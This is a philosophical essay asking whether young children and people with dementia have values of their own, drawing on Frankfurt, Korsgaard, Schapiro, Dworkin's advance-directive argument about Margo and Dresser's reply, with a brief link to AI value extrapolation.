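# Caring without reflection: whether young children and people with dementia have values of their own

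## The question and the terms it needs

Some of what people want matters to them in a way that the rest does not, and philosophers of action disagree about what makes the difference. On one influential family of views, a desire is truly a person's own only if she has thought about it and approves of it. Young children and many people with dementia do little or none of this thinking, so these views seem to imply that they have desires but no values. Critics answer that such people plainly care about other people and about things, and that their caring is as much their own as anyone's. The dispute bears on medical decisions for people with dementia and on some proposals for what should guide a very powerful AI.

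Much of the writing on dementia discusses the same patient. In 1991 Andrew Firlik published *Margo's Logo*, a short article in a medical journal about a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom he had met as a medical student. Carter (2022) recounts in *Advance Directives* that Margo painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in what looked like random order, and seemed unable to remember people's names. Firlik came to describe her as "undeniably one of the happiest people" he had known, though his first intuitions about such a life had been quite different. Dale, in *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives*, also quotes Firlik's phrase "carefree, always cheerful", but cautions that he did not mention the early stages of her illness, which may have been confusing and frightening. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin later asked readers to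 imagine that Margo had once signed instructions refusing life-saving treatment. Some later writers, including Dale, report those instructions as fact.

An ordinary three-year-old girl whose baby brother has a fever might cry when he cries, fetch him her own blanket, and ask at breakfast the next day whether he is better. In *Sibling Caregiving*, Kramer and Hamilton (2023) hold that even very young children are sensitive to their siblings' physical and emotional needs and act on them. They open with the real case of a five-year-old boy in Arizona who, in 2017, found his mother collapsed in the shower and believed she had died. He wrapped his two-month-old sister in a blanket and carried her to the neighbours because, on their account, he did not want her to be distressed. A single secondhand story cannot prove what he was thinking, but it is hard to explain the blanket without supposing that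 he cared about his sister's wellbeing.

Does Margo value painting, or does she only want to paint whenever the brushes come out? Is the girl's concern for her brother a value of her own, or a wish that happens to occur in her, as hunger does? Margo's happiness does not settle the matter, because a person can be content all day without caring about anything in particular. We would learn more from how she reacted if somebody tore up the picture. The girl's tears do not settle it either, because small children often cry when others do, and a child may want a noise to stop without caring about the one who makes it. Her question at breakfast is better evidence, because the baby is quiet then.

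The two cases also differ. Margo once reflected on her life as other adults do, so her earlier convictions can conflict with what she wants now. The girl has no such past, only a future self who may not agree with her. Jaworska (2007), in *Caring and Internality*, nevertheless groups young children and people with Alzheimer's disease together as "marginal agents", people at the edge of what philosophers usually count as agency. The grouping makes sense in one respect, since both groups cast doubt on the idea that reflection is what makes a wish someone's own.

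### Six terms

A **desire** is a state of wanting something, such as a cup of tea. Sider notes in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* that a desire need not lead to action; a person can want tea and stay in her chair.

A **second-order desire** is a desire about one of your own desires. A smoker who craves a cigarette has a first-order desire, and if she also wants not to want it, she has a second-order desire. Harry Frankfurt, the American philosopher who introduced much of this vocabulary, based his account of what a person is on the human ability to form second-order desires.

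**Reflective endorsement** is considering a desire of one's own and approving of being moved by it. This takes more than a second-order desire, which can arise as suddenly as a craving. For example, a woman might notice that she keeps wanting to phone her brother on Sundays, although he is poor company. If she wonders whether it is only guilt, concludes that it is not, and is glad that the desire leads her to call, she has endorsed it. Most people endorse very few of their desires this deliberately, so philosophers who give reflection a central role have to say whether people must actually reflect or only be able to.

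**Caring** is a lasting pattern of emotions and desires centred on how some person or thing fares. Packard, in *Marginal Agents*, gives the example of someone who cares about his father, and so feels joy when his father succeeds and sorrow when his father suffers. A single desire, such as a wish for tea, ends once it is satisfied, but a son who cares about his father may be proud of him one month and worried about his cough the next, and what he wants changes with what his father needs. Philosophers disagree about whether caring also requires reflection, and Jaworska argues that it does not.

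**Valuing** is caring about something while also judging, at least implicitly, that it is worth caring about. A man may be miserable whenever his football club loses and still sincerely say that it is a silly thing to mind about. He cares about the club without valuing it. His neighbour sings in a choir and thinks the singing is worth the trouble. She would now see losing interest in it as a loss, and perhaps a mistake. On Jaworska's account, as Carter reports it, people who value something think they are right to value it. People can make this judgment without forming a theory or even a sentence, which is why it is an open question whether someone with dementia can still make it.

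The last and hardest term is **own**. A wish is a person's own, in the sense used here, when it reflects what she stands for and does not merely occur in her. This is narrower than the trivial sense in which every wish is its owner's because nobody else has it. For example, a mourner might feel a sudden urge to laugh at a funeral. The urge occurs in him, but he could truthfully say that he doesn't want to laugh, and nobody would take the urge as a guide to what he stands for. His wish to comfort the widow, however, is his own in the narrower sense. Philosophers call wishes like this one "internal" and those like the urge to laugh "external".

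An ordinary adult like the mourner can tell us which of the two he disowns. That test fails for people who neither endorse nor disown anything. One might conclude that none of their wishes is internal, or that the mourner's verdict was only a sign of something deeper, which people who give no verdicts can also have. Much of the disagreement about Margo and the three-year-old girl is over which of these conclusions is right.

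"A value of one's own" is therefore a loose phrase that covers whatever a person cares about or values, provided that the attitude is hers in the narrower sense. It has to be loose because a defender of Margo could argue either that she still judges some things to be worth caring about, or that caring is enough without any such judgment. The evidence might support one of these claims and not the other.

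### Welfare, responsibility, decisions and values

The question of whether Margo or the child has values of her own is easy to confuse with three other questions about them, and people often treat an answer to one as an answer to another.

Hardly anyone disputes that the *welfare* of young children and people with dementia matters. A newborn in pain has a claim to relief whether or not the baby has values. According to Jaworska's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, when patients have never been able to decide for themselves, medical law has someone else decide according to their best interests. In practice, this has traditionally meant general goods such as comfort, freedom from pain and the development of their capacities. A nursing home could keep Margo warm, fed and cheerful on that basis without asking what she cares about.

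Whether young children and people with dementia are *responsible* for what they do is a separate question from whether they have values. When a three-year-old bites her brother, or a man with dementia accuses his daughter of stealing his wallet, most of us don't blame them, or blame them much less than we would a healthy adult. We doubt that they understood what they were doing or could have held back. But we can doubt this and still think that the girl loves her brother very much.

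The question of whether young children and people with dementia may *decide for themselves* is the closest to the question of whether they have values of their own, and the one most often confused with it. The ability to decide varies with the decision. A person may be unable to follow a complicated medical choice and still decide everyday matters perfectly well, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Waissbluth's *Rethinking autonomy in Alzheimer's disease* argues that patients' autonomy comes in degrees and that they often exercise it with the help of others. Her example is Hogeweyk, a village for people with dementia with its own supermarkets, cafés and cinema, where every worker is trained in dementia care and residents can move about more freely than elsewhere.

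A person who cannot make decisions may still have values. The encyclopedia entry separates the ability to hold values from the ability to act on them in the complicated circumstances of real life, and many brain disorders damage the ability to act first. A woman in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may still value her family ties or believe that helping others is good. Yet her short-term memory may be so poor that she is always confused about where she is in the day and cannot work out how to act on either value. She would fail most tests of decision-making capacity, but it would be a mistake to infer that nothing matters to her, because what she has lost is the ability to work out how to pursue what she values.

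The remaining question, and the one at issue here, is whether these people have *values that others should heed*. The encyclopedia entry gives a case that isolates this question. A child needs medical treatment but cannot understand the options, or would choose on impulse. The treatments differ in how they would affect her relationships with people she loves, or her chances of continuing to paint or dance. Nobody proposes that she should choose, but an adult who picked the treatment "a reasonable person" would want, without asking what dancing means to her, would have left something out.

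Someone who decides for another person can give weight to one of that person's values and still decide against it. A person who has never been able to make her own decisions may value something that would wreck everything else she values, and not see that it would. Whoever decides for her may then have to protect her other values.

This question is harder to separate from the one about welfare than from the others. According to the encyclopedia entry, on any reasonable theory of well-being, a large part of what is good for a person is getting what she values or succeeding in what she cares about. If that is right, nobody can work out what is good for the dancing child without knowing what she cares about. The two questions can still have different answers for young infants and people with the most severe brain damage. According to the entry, they lack even the starting points from which someone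 else could reconstruct a point of view, but they can be in pain, and their pain matters.

### Which people, and at what stage

The President's Council on Bioethics' *Taking Care* (2005) defines Alzheimer's disease as a progressive degenerative brain disease that impairs memory and causes dementia. Clinicians commonly divide its course into three stages, though the boundaries are blurred and patients vary a lot. In *mild* dementia, a person forgets recent events, struggles with money and planning, and sometimes can't find a word, but she can usually talk about her own life, say what she wants and think about whether she ought to want it. In *moderate* dementia, she loses track of dates and places and needs help with dressing or cooking. She rarely reflects for long, but she typically still has likes and dislikes, old memories and affection for familiar people, and can say simple things about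 them. In *severe* dementia, she has few words or none, depends on others for eating and washing, and may not recognize her own children. She often still responds to touch, music and a familiar tone of voice.

Fuchs (2020), in *Embodiment and personal identity in dementia*, describes the whole course of dementia as a loss of reflexivity, the ability to step back and take a view of oneself. He contrasts this with "body memory", which he thinks lasts into the late stages. Body memory includes practised skills, the feel of a familiar room, ways of sharing pleasure with others, and a person's characteristic manner. His argument is philosophical, not clinical, and a habit can survive without the person caring about it, as when a woman folds napkins only from long practice. Still, if Fuchs is right, the losses are uneven, and patients lose reflection well before much else that makes them recognizably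 themselves.

The loss is also gradual. Auguste Deter, whom Alois Alzheimer diagnosed in 1901 as the first patient with the disease, complained that she had, so to speak, lost herself. Fuchs takes her remark to show that somebody was still there to notice the loss. The remark also shows that she could still reflect when she was ill enough to be diagnosed, so the hard cases for a theory of values are mainly in the moderate and severe stages. Dale describes Margo as a late-stage patient, but she attends an art class and leafs through novels, which sounds more like the moderate stage. Alzheimer's disease is also not the only cause of dementia. Some forms of frontotemporal dementia damage concern for other people early, while memory is still fairly good, so what is true of Margo need not be true of every patient.

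"Young children" here means children from about one to about five. Younger infants have a welfare, but it is doubtful that they have lasting cares. By about five, many children can talk about what they and other people want, so it is harder to claim that they do not reflect at all. An argument that works for a four-year-old who explains why she is sad about her grandfather may fail for a fourteen-month-old who pats a crying playmate, because the two differ in nearly every ability that philosophers have proposed as the mark of having values.

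### Why it matters whose wishes count

*Value extrapolation* means working out what people would want under improved conditions, such as more knowledge, and using that as a guide. A host does this on a small scale when she withholds cake from a guest who asks for a slice without knowing it contains nuts he is allergic to. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, would have a very powerful AI act on what humanity's extrapolated wishes agree on. Any such procedure starts from somebody's wishes, so its designers have to decide whose wishes to include, and which ones. If they include only reflectively endorsed wishes, Margo and the three-year-old girl contribute nothing, and the AI would look after them only as far as other people want it to. If caring is enough, the girl's wish for her baby brother to recover is included.

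## The view that reflection makes a wish one's own

The case for requiring reflection starts with adults who struggle against something they want. A man addicted to heroin may crave it all day and hate the craving. If a friend handed him a dose and told him he had wanted it, the friend would be right in a way but would have badly misunderstood him. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, tried to explain what the friend had missed. Many later writers start from his answer, including some who reject it.

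### Frankfurt's three addicts

Frankfurt thought that people and animals both want things, and that some animals even seem to deliberate. But it seemed to him that only people have second-order desires.

Frankfurt used the word *will* for whichever first-order desire moves someone to act. Someone can want to have a desire without wanting it to be their will. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who treats addicts and would like to know what craving a drug is like. He wants to want the drug, but he has no wish to take it, and he might sensibly make sure that he can't. A man who wants his desire to concentrate on his work to govern what he does, by contrast, has what Frankfurt called a *second-order volition*, which is a desire that a certain desire be one's will. Frankfurt held that having second-order volitions is essential to being a person.

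Frankfurt calls a creature with first-order desires but no second-order volitions a *wanton*. He means only that a wanton doesn't care which of his desires he acts on, not that he is dissolute. A wanton may be clever and plan carefully how to get what he wants, but he never asks whether he wants to be moved by the desires he acts on. Frankfurt counted all nonhuman animals that have desires and "all very young children" as wantons.

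Frankfurt then described three addicts with the same physical addiction, none of whom can resist the drug. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he sides with the wish to refrain. Frankfurt argued that by taking sides, the addict makes that wish more truly his own and withdraws himself from the craving, so he can truthfully say that the craving moves him against his will. The wanton addict may have the same two desires, but he takes no side and has no stake in which is stronger. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it faded, so the craving is his own even though he could not have resisted it.

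Frankfurt compares two addicts who have the same craving and differ only in their attitude to it. If the craving is alien to one and not to the other, neither its strength nor its physical cause can explain the difference.

Second-order volitions also need not be deliberate, moral or even sensible. Frankfurt says that some people are naturally moved by kindness when they want to be kind, without forethought or effort. Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, which comes from his 2004 lectures, added that people may take a stand on their own feelings without pausing and without full awareness. This is less than reflective endorsement as defined earlier, and it protects his view from the objection that ordinary adults hardly ever examine their desires. Other philosophers ask for more. Taylor (1976), in *Responsibility for Self*, remarks that his dog "evaluates"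 a beefsteak positively, but he is interested in people who class their own desires as noble or base, courageous or cowardly, which few four-year-olds could do.

### What makes the second-order desire one's own?

Suppose a woman wants a promotion but wishes she did not want it. Her family taught her as a girl that ambition is unbecoming. Frankfurt's account seems to imply that the wish to be rid of her ambition is her own and the ambition is not, but the reverse could easily be true.

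Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, made the general objection that second-order desires are themselves only desires, so bringing them into a conflict just adds more competing desires. A person could be a wanton about his second-order desires, not caring which of them prevailed. If a third-order desire is needed to settle the matter, the same question arises about that desire, and so on without end.

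Frankfurt anticipated the regress of higher-order desires. He wrote in 1971 that when someone identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question to ask. Watson thought this arbitrary, because refusing to form a desire of a still higher order does not explain why the last one formed has any special authority.

Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, lists the ideas Frankfurt introduced to deal with the problem, including wholeheartedness and satisfaction, and doubts that they fully succeed. In a 1987 essay, Frankfurt gave the example of someone checking a sum. She could go on checking forever, but stopping is not arbitrary once she is confident that another check would give the same total. Similarly, a person can stop asking what she wants to be moved by when she is *wholehearted*, meaning that she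 is not divided about it and has no reason to think further reflection would change her mind. In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), he went further and explained wholeheartedness as being satisfied with one's desires, which means having no inclination to change them.

This is a better answer than the one Watson attacked, because satisfaction of this kind is the absence of any urge to change, so it adds no further desire that would need endorsing. But it creates a new difficulty about children. The three-year-old girl who wants her baby brother to get well has no reservations about wanting it, so if undivided wanting is enough, she is as wholehearted as anyone.

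Frankfurt did not accept this. He required a person's satisfaction to come from some appreciation of how things are with her, and in his 2004 lectures he still described small children as "wantonly unreflective". In the same lectures he also said that people usually identify with the contents of their own minds without effort, and that this is in large measure "simply the default condition". He can hold both views only if the default condition belongs to people who could have stepped back and objected. His mature view therefore depends much more on the ability to step back than on actually doing so.

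Watson's own proposal would not help the girl. He thought that people mostly ask which course of action is worth pursuing, and seldom ask which of their desires they want to be moved by. He defined a person's values as the principles and ends that she would say, in a calm and honest moment, make for a good and defensible life. He admitted that it is something of a fiction to say most adults have a coherent set of these.

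### Caring as wanting to go on wanting

Frankfurt made caring central in his later work. *The importance of what we care about* (Frankfurt, 1982) describes a person who cares about something as invested in it, so that she stands to lose when it does badly and to gain when it does well. Taken alone, this description does not require any particular attitude to her own desires, and it fits a girl with a sick brother quite well.

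In the 2004 lectures, Frankfurt imagines someone with an idle inclination to flick away a crumb. He is willing to act on it, so he doesn't object to his desire, but he doesn't care about the crumb and wouldn't mind if the inclination vanished. When we do care about something, Frankfurt says, "We want to go on wanting it", at least until we have reached the goal. We feel we have lapsed if we neglect the desire, and we are disposed to refresh it if it starts to fade.

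Suppose that for thirty years a father has wanted his grown-up daughter to be happy. For Frankfurt, even a first-order desire that has lasted this long counts as caring only if the father also wants it to continue. If he noticed that he had gone weeks without thinking of her, he would be troubled and might call her. He cares about his daughter, but part of his caring is a desire about a desire. Frankfurt therefore lists caring and love among the things that people can do only because they can divide their consciousness and look at themselves.

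There is good reason to require more than a lasting desire, because a smoker can crave cigarettes for thirty years without caring about them. But Jaworska argues that wanting to keep wanting something is the wrong way to distinguish caring from craving, because caring needs no reflection.

Frankfurt's later account doesn't require a person to judge that something is worth caring about before she cares about it, so caring doesn't depend on valuing. People don't reason their way into love, and they often can't stop loving by deciding to. Frankfurt thinks that parents ordinarily see their children as valuable because they love them, rather than loving them because they have noticed how valuable they are. The account does still require a person to take an interest in her own desires.

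### Korsgaard's argument from self-consciousness

Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, argues that a self-conscious being must take a view of her own desires. Kant inspired her account, which she describes as close to Frankfurt's.

Korsgaard says that an animal's attention is fixed on the world, and "its desires are its will". People can also attend to their desires. Suppose a woman is furious with a colleague and starts typing a sharp reply. Then she notices that she is angry and that this is why she wants to send it. The impulse no longer dominates her, and she has to ask whether it is a reason to send the reply. As long as she reflects, she can't act without an answer. When Korsgaard says that someone has a reason, she means that their desire survives this scrutiny.

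The regress threatens here too, since whatever the woman appeals to may itself need a justification. Korsgaard answers that the woman's scrutiny ends in a principle she regards as expressing herself. The principle comes from what Korsgaard calls a *practical identity*, "a description under which you value yourself", such as being someone's friend or belonging to a certain religion. The woman might delete the message because she does not see herself as the kind of person who humiliates people at work. Her wish to stay on decent terms with the colleague is then her own, because she chose to act on it and her choice expressed who she takes herself to be.

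Korsgaard concludes that an adult cannot really be a wanton. She argues that a man who follows every impulse is treating the desire of the moment as a reason, and that his commitment to the principle of acting on such desires counts as a second-order volition. Frankfurt thought that some adults might be wantons.

In *Universality and the Reflective Self*, Nagel questions whether noticing a desire means we must decide whether to endorse it. We can notice that we are mortal, for example, without having to decide anything about it. He accepts that we have to choose how to act, but still asks why the reflective self must either endorse or reject a desire. Korsgaard could reply that a woman who has written a message in anger must do something with it, even if she only leaves it in her drafts.

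A different limit matters more for young children. Korsgaard claims that the mind needs a reason *at least as long as it reflects*, so someone who never steps back from her desires may not need one. The argument gives good grounds for thinking that a reflective adult's wishes need her endorsement, but it does not show that an unreflective child's wishes fail to be hers. Frankfurt himself says that reflection disrupts an original wholeness, which people recover by accepting themselves. If so, a child who has not yet lost that wholeness may not need to recover it.

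### Schapiro on childhood

Tamar Schapiro, an American philosopher who also works in the Kantian tradition, offers a reason. Schapiro (1999) begins *What is a child?* with the observation that treating someone like a child is normally wrong, unless the person is one. By this she means, roughly, treating people as though their lives and choices were not entirely up to them. Schapiro asks what could justify such treatment.

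Schapiro answers that a child does not yet have a settled will with authority over her impulses. She compares childhood with what political philosophers call the state of nature, in which people live together without a government. They still make claims and get into disputes, but no institution has the authority to settle them. Children, similarly, have conflicting wishes. A four-year-old who wants both to keep her toy and to please her friend will end up doing something, but Schapiro thinks she has no established point of view from which one wish could count as her decision and the other as a temptation.

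An adult, by contrast, has made herself into a unified agent and can speak "in her own voice", according to PLATO's *What is a child*, a commentary by an organization that promotes philosophy in schools. On this view, children become unified partly through play, in which they try on different selves, and adults have a duty to help them grow out of childhood. The commentary doubts that this definition of an adult fits our ordinary judgments about who is a child. That doubt seems fair, since many forty-year-olds are not very unified, yet few people think others may therefore choose their doctors for them.

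Gheaus (2015), in *Unfinished Adults and Defective Children*, places Schapiro in a tradition going back to Aristotle that sees childhood as a state of lacking something. But Schapiro need not think that children's lives go badly. *Saplings or Caterpillars* interprets her claim as being about what we owe children and adults, especially respect and control over their own lives.

### What the view explains

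Some of what goes on in a person's mind happens to her much as a twitch does. In his 2004 lectures, Frankfurt describes a father who suddenly feels a desire to kill the son he loves, and is horrified by it. Frankfurt says that the desire gives the father no reason at all to kill his son, whereas many philosophers would say that it gives him a very weak reason, which much stronger reasons outweigh. Frankfurt's view seems right, because we would be alarmed by a father who counted the urge as a reason to kill his son, even if he then decided against it.

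The example also shows that a desire can be strong without having authority. A desire that a person rejects may still overpower her, but Frankfurt says it then rules only as a tyrant does. This affects how other people should treat her. If the unwilling addict asks his sister to hide his money and she later refuses to give it back, she is siding with him against a craving he disowns, not overriding his wishes. The clause in CEV about "the people we wished we were" draws on a similar idea.

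The view also accounts for whims. The man who idly wants to flick the crumb has not rejected his desire, but nobody wrongs him by clearing the table first, because he has no commitment to that desire for them to disregard.

Still, these examples don't prove that endorsement is what makes a desire one's own. The father rejects the urge to kill his son, but he also loves him. The urge may be alien to him because of that love, in which case his rejection is only how someone who can reflect expresses it.

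### What follows for a child and for a man with dementia

Frankfurt gave no age at which a child stops being a wanton. A fourteen-month-old seems clearly to be one. A four-year-old may not be, because a child who says she doesn't want to be scared of the neighbour's dog is already expressing a wish about her own feelings, and Frankfurt doesn't require deep thought. She may also say that she is a big sister now and that big sisters don't hit, which looks like the beginning of a practical identity. Schapiro would probably see her as trying on a self that she cannot yet hold to when she is tired.

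Suppose a child who does none of this gives her last biscuit to her crying brother, although she badly wants to eat it. On Frankfurt's view she is a wanton, so she has no stake in which desire she acts on. Her wish to comfort him may have been stronger at that moment, but it was no more truly hers than her wish for the biscuit. Frankfurt says this about the wanton addict, and he says that all very young children are wantons. Most parents would find it very hard to believe that she cannot yet love her brother, but this follows from his later account, in which love depends on being able to step back from oneself.

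Suppose a man with moderate dementia waits at the window every afternoon for his wife to visit. He may have endorsed his love for her many times in fifty years of marriage, but Frankfurt says in the 2004 lectures that what counts is our current effort to define and manage ourselves, not how we came to be as we are. So the past endorsement does not settle whether the wish is the man's own today. If his daughter asked whether he would rather stop missing his wife, he might indignantly say no, and that would probably be enough for Frankfurt. A week later he might be unable to follow the question, though he would still be waiting at the window. A defender of Frankfurt's view could say that the wish is the man's own as long as he could still answer on a good day, but she would then have to explain what changes when he no longer has good days.

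Frankfurt's 1971 article discusses children and animals but not dementia, so these conclusions about the man are inferences from his theory. He did accept the more general claim that some human beings might not be persons in his sense. He used "person" as a technical term for a creature with a certain kind of will, and conceded that his usage was somewhat arbitrary in borderline cases.

Defenders of the view can also hold that people who don't reflect have claims on us. Korsgaard argues that we have obligations to other living things, even though they plainly do not endorse their desires. Schapiro thinks that adults owe children help in becoming able to govern themselves. Her account is harder to extend to the man at the window. She asks what could justify treating *anyone* as a child, and that question applies to him too, but nobody can help him work his way out of dementia. If his daughter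 may decide things for him, the reason can't be that she is preparing him to decide for himself.

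## Dworkin's view that the earlier, reflective self decides for the person with dementia

The man at the window may have decided years ago how he wanted others to treat him now. Dworkin argued in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986) that such a decision still binds the people who look after him, and he developed the argument in *Life's Dominion* (1993). He pointed out that we can think of the man as a person with dementia and attend to what he is like today, or as a person who has *become* demented in the course of a longer life. Dworkin based his conclusions on the second view.

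Dworkin's arguments depend on the person with dementia being the same person as the earlier, healthy one. Some philosophers deny this because they think nobody survives losing nearly all the memories and traits that connect them with their past. Dworkin held that a person survives even the most serious dementia, but admitted that he would have to give up many of his conclusions if he was wrong.

### Why we let people make bad decisions

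Dworkin starts with competent adults. We let them make terrible investments, smoke and refuse life-saving treatment, and he asks why.

One popular answer is that people generally know what is good for them better than anyone else does, so we do better in the long run by letting them decide for themselves, even if they are sometimes wrong. Dworkin calls this the *evidentiary view*. On this view, people with serious dementia have no right to autonomy, since someone who can no longer follow an argument is unlikely to know better than their doctors what is good for them.

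Dworkin thinks the evidentiary view, that we should respect people's choices because they are good judges of their own interests, is wrong. We also let people do what they themselves believe is bad for them. Many smokers think they would be better off if they stopped, and a patient may refuse a treatment he needs so that somebody else can have it. If we have to respect these choices too, the evidentiary view can't explain why.

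Dworkin prefers the *integrity view*, on which autonomy matters because it makes each of us responsible for shaping a life with a character of its own. We let a patient choose to die rather than lose his legs because we accept that his life should follow his values, even if we don't share them. The integrity view doesn't require anyone to be very consistent. Dworkin says that the right to autonomy protects people's *capacity* to live by their own convictions, and that some people will largely waste it.

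Whether someone with dementia has a right to autonomy then depends on how much of this capacity he has left. Dworkin thinks that a man with mild dementia keeps the right if his choices are fairly stable, fit his earlier character and contradict each other no more than other people's do, but that he has lost it if his demands systematically conflict or show no coherent character. Dworkin adds that he has perhaps also lost it if his choices break radically with his earlier values. That seems doubtful, because an accountant who gives away his savings and joins a monastery also breaks with his earlier values, and we don't usually conclude that he can no longer run his life.

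Dworkin insists that the capacity for autonomy must be judged for the person as a whole. A patient might be able to understand a choice between staying at home and moving to an institution, but he has no right to make it unwisely if he has lost the general capacity to direct his life. Having good days doesn't give him that right either, because Dworkin holds that autonomy requires the capacity to give structure to a *continuing* life, which nobody can have periodically. A patient without this capacity still has a right that others act in his best interests, and what he wants may matter a great deal in working out what those are.

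### Deciding in advance

A woman who writes an advance directive about dementia is deciding what kind of life she wants to have led. On the integrity view, autonomy protects this kind of decision, and Dworkin calls the right to make it *precedent autonomy*. The obvious objection is that autonomy concerns only what people want now. If so, her old directive is at most evidence of her present wishes, and we should ignore it when she plainly wants something else.

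Dworkin defends his view with the case of a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later asks for one. He later needs blood and begs for it. Dworkin thinks we should give it to him if he is competent, because he has changed his mind. But suppose an accident has temporarily deranged him, and he will be appalled when he recovers if he has been given blood. Dworkin believes giving it to him would then violate his autonomy, even though he wants it at the time. A past decision can therefore outweigh a present wish when the person has lost the capacity to revoke the decision.

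The deranged Witness's later regret might seem to be the only reason to refuse him blood. Dworkin replies that we would give blood to a competent Witness who asked for it, even if we were sure he would be horrified the next day. This shows that future regret alone doesn't justify refusing a transfusion, but regret could still matter when the Witness is also deranged. A person with advanced Alzheimer's disease will never recover and regret what was done, so the example supports Dworkin's conclusion about dementia less strongly than he suggests.

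Dworkin wrote that if a patient once refused life-prolonging care and now pleads for it, his right to autonomy "unambiguously requires that his pleas now be denied". He thought we might be unable to deny them, or might have other good reasons to give in, but that we would then be violating the patient's autonomy. He also limited the right to people who had made a decision about the circumstances they are now in. He mentioned a family who persuaded a judge to end a man's treatment by arguing that he had been vigorous and active and so would not have wanted to go on. In Dworkin's view, the man was not exercising his autonomy, because other people were making a life for him that they thought suited him.

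### Critical and experiential interests

In *Life's Dominion*, Dworkin also argued that following a directive can be best for the patient. To do this, he divided people's interests into two kinds. *Experiential interests* are interests in having enjoyable experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones. Byers (2020), in *Eudaimonia and well-being*, gives the examples of eating when hungry and feeling the warmth of a heater on a cold day. People who don't share someone's tastes are not making a mistake, and Dworkin says their lives are no worse for it.

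*Critical interests* rest on a person's convictions about what makes her life good. Suppose a village doctor believes that being useful to her neighbours gives her life its point. She doesn't enjoy getting up at three in the morning to see a patient, but she would think she had failed if she stopped going. Her interest in being useful is a critical one, and it can be met or frustrated without her feeling anything. If the patients she thought she had cured were getting worse, her life would have gone less well than she believed.

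Dworkin thinks people need a sense of their lives as a whole to form such convictions. The doctor can enjoy a cup of coffee whatever else has happened to her, but she can't judge whether retiring early would be a betrayal or a well-earned rest without considering what she has been trying to do for the last thirty years. Dworkin compares a life to a story, whose ending can suit or spoil what came before it. People with serious dementia no longer have a sense of what Dworkin, quoted in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, calls "a whole life, a past joined to a future".

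Dworkin concludes that someone like Margo has no present opinion about her critical interests. She still has critical interests, though, because the convictions she formed earlier were about her whole life, including the years with dementia. Unlike Frankfurt, who looked to the stand a person takes on her desires now, Dworkin thinks Margo's own values are the ones she held before she became ill. He considers her pleasure in painting only an experiential interest.

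### Margo's directive

In the imagined case, Margo signed a refusal of life-saving treatment while she was still competent, to apply if she developed Alzheimer's disease. Bae (2018), in *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients*, supposes that she now catches pneumonia, which will kill her if untreated, and that she says she enjoys her life and wants the treatment.

Dworkin argues that respect for Margo's autonomy and concern for her welfare both favour following the directive and letting her die, although we might expect concern for her welfare to favour treating her.

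Dworkin argues from autonomy that Margo can no longer direct her life by her own convictions, so her present wish to live is not an exercise of autonomy and cannot cancel an earlier one. The directive was her last decision on the matter while she was in charge of her life, so anyone who respects her right to run her life has to carry out the directive.

Dworkin argues from welfare that critical interests matter more than experiential ones to how well a life goes. Margo judged that spending the end of her life with dementia would make it a worse life, and she has formed no opposing conviction since. The treatment would give her more days to enjoy, but it would make her life as a whole worse by the only standard she has ever set for it. Dworkin concludes that it is not in her best interests to go on living.

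The argument from welfare covers more patients than the argument from autonomy, because it depends only on Margo's convictions, not on a signed decision. In his 1986 article, Dworkin had already allowed that guesses about what a patient would have wanted may help show what is best for him. If the welfare argument works, it could also count against treating happy patients who never signed anything, as long as their families could show what they used to believe.

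### Dresser's reply

Dresser (1995), an American law professor, gave an early reply in *Dworkin on Dementia*. She argued that when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives, doctors should sometimes disregard directives that would hasten their deaths. She doubted that many people have the kind of plan for their whole lives that Dworkin describes, and thought that most take things more as they come.

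Dresser also argued that people who sign directives often don't know what they are deciding about. A patient who refuses an operation can ask her surgeon what will happen without it, but a healthy woman of fifty who refuses treatment for her future self has mostly heard that dementia is horrible and degrading. Bae reports that Dresser thought it was justified paternalism to ignore a directive based on such mistakes and save somebody "as contented and active as Margo". Dresser's later essay *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018) cites psychological research which found that people often overestimate how much an illness or injury would reduce their well-being, and that many people who become disabled adjust better than healthy people expect. This research is about illness and injury in general, so it supports her claim about dementia only indirectly, but she adds that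 doctors and caregivers often see patients with dementia adapt as well.

Dresser's most direct objection is that the patient has interests now. Margo has probably forgotten why she signed the directive, and her words and actions express different preferences. Letting her die would take away a life she enjoys for the sake of values that no longer mean anything to her.

In *Treatment Decisions for Dementia Patients*, a paper for the President's Council on Bioethics, Dresser (2004) discussed what families may decide when a patient has left no clear instructions. She did not conclude that doctors must always prolong life. She thought families should not be allowed to refuse oral antibiotics for someone with mild dementia who still enjoys many activities and relationships. Refusing major surgery for someone with moderate dementia was a much closer case, because the patient might suffer a great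 deal without understanding why. Many people, she noted, defend refusing a feeding tube for a patient who is barely conscious. She also pointed out that few patients have directives, and that most directives only name someone to make decisions. Margo's detailed instructions are therefore unusual, and a theory about them will not help most families.

### An answer for Dworkin

Dworkin himself says that people are poor judges of their interests in circumstances they have never encountered, so Dresser's point about ignorance would be decisive if the evidentiary view were correct. But he had rejected that view, and on the integrity view a directive need not be a prediction about how its author will feel. The Hastings Center's *Avoiding Dementia, Causing Moral Distress* discusses the legal scholar Norman Cantor, whose directive calls for him to stop eating and drinking if he develops dementia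 and declines to a certain point. According to Byers, Cantor thinks that living with dementia, contentedly or not, conflicts with his "personal vision of dignity". His directive therefore does not depend on a prediction that he would be unhappy.

Bae uses this point to defend Dworkin. In her version of the case, Margo refused treatment because she believed that dementia would take away her self-awareness and her ability to plan, and that a life without them would not be worthwhile. Bae reads the directive as refusing treatment only if dementia does take these things away. On this reading, Margo's caregivers should find out whether it has, and treat her if it hasn't. If it has, her happiness is irrelevant, because she never gave avoiding misery as her reason for refusing treatment.

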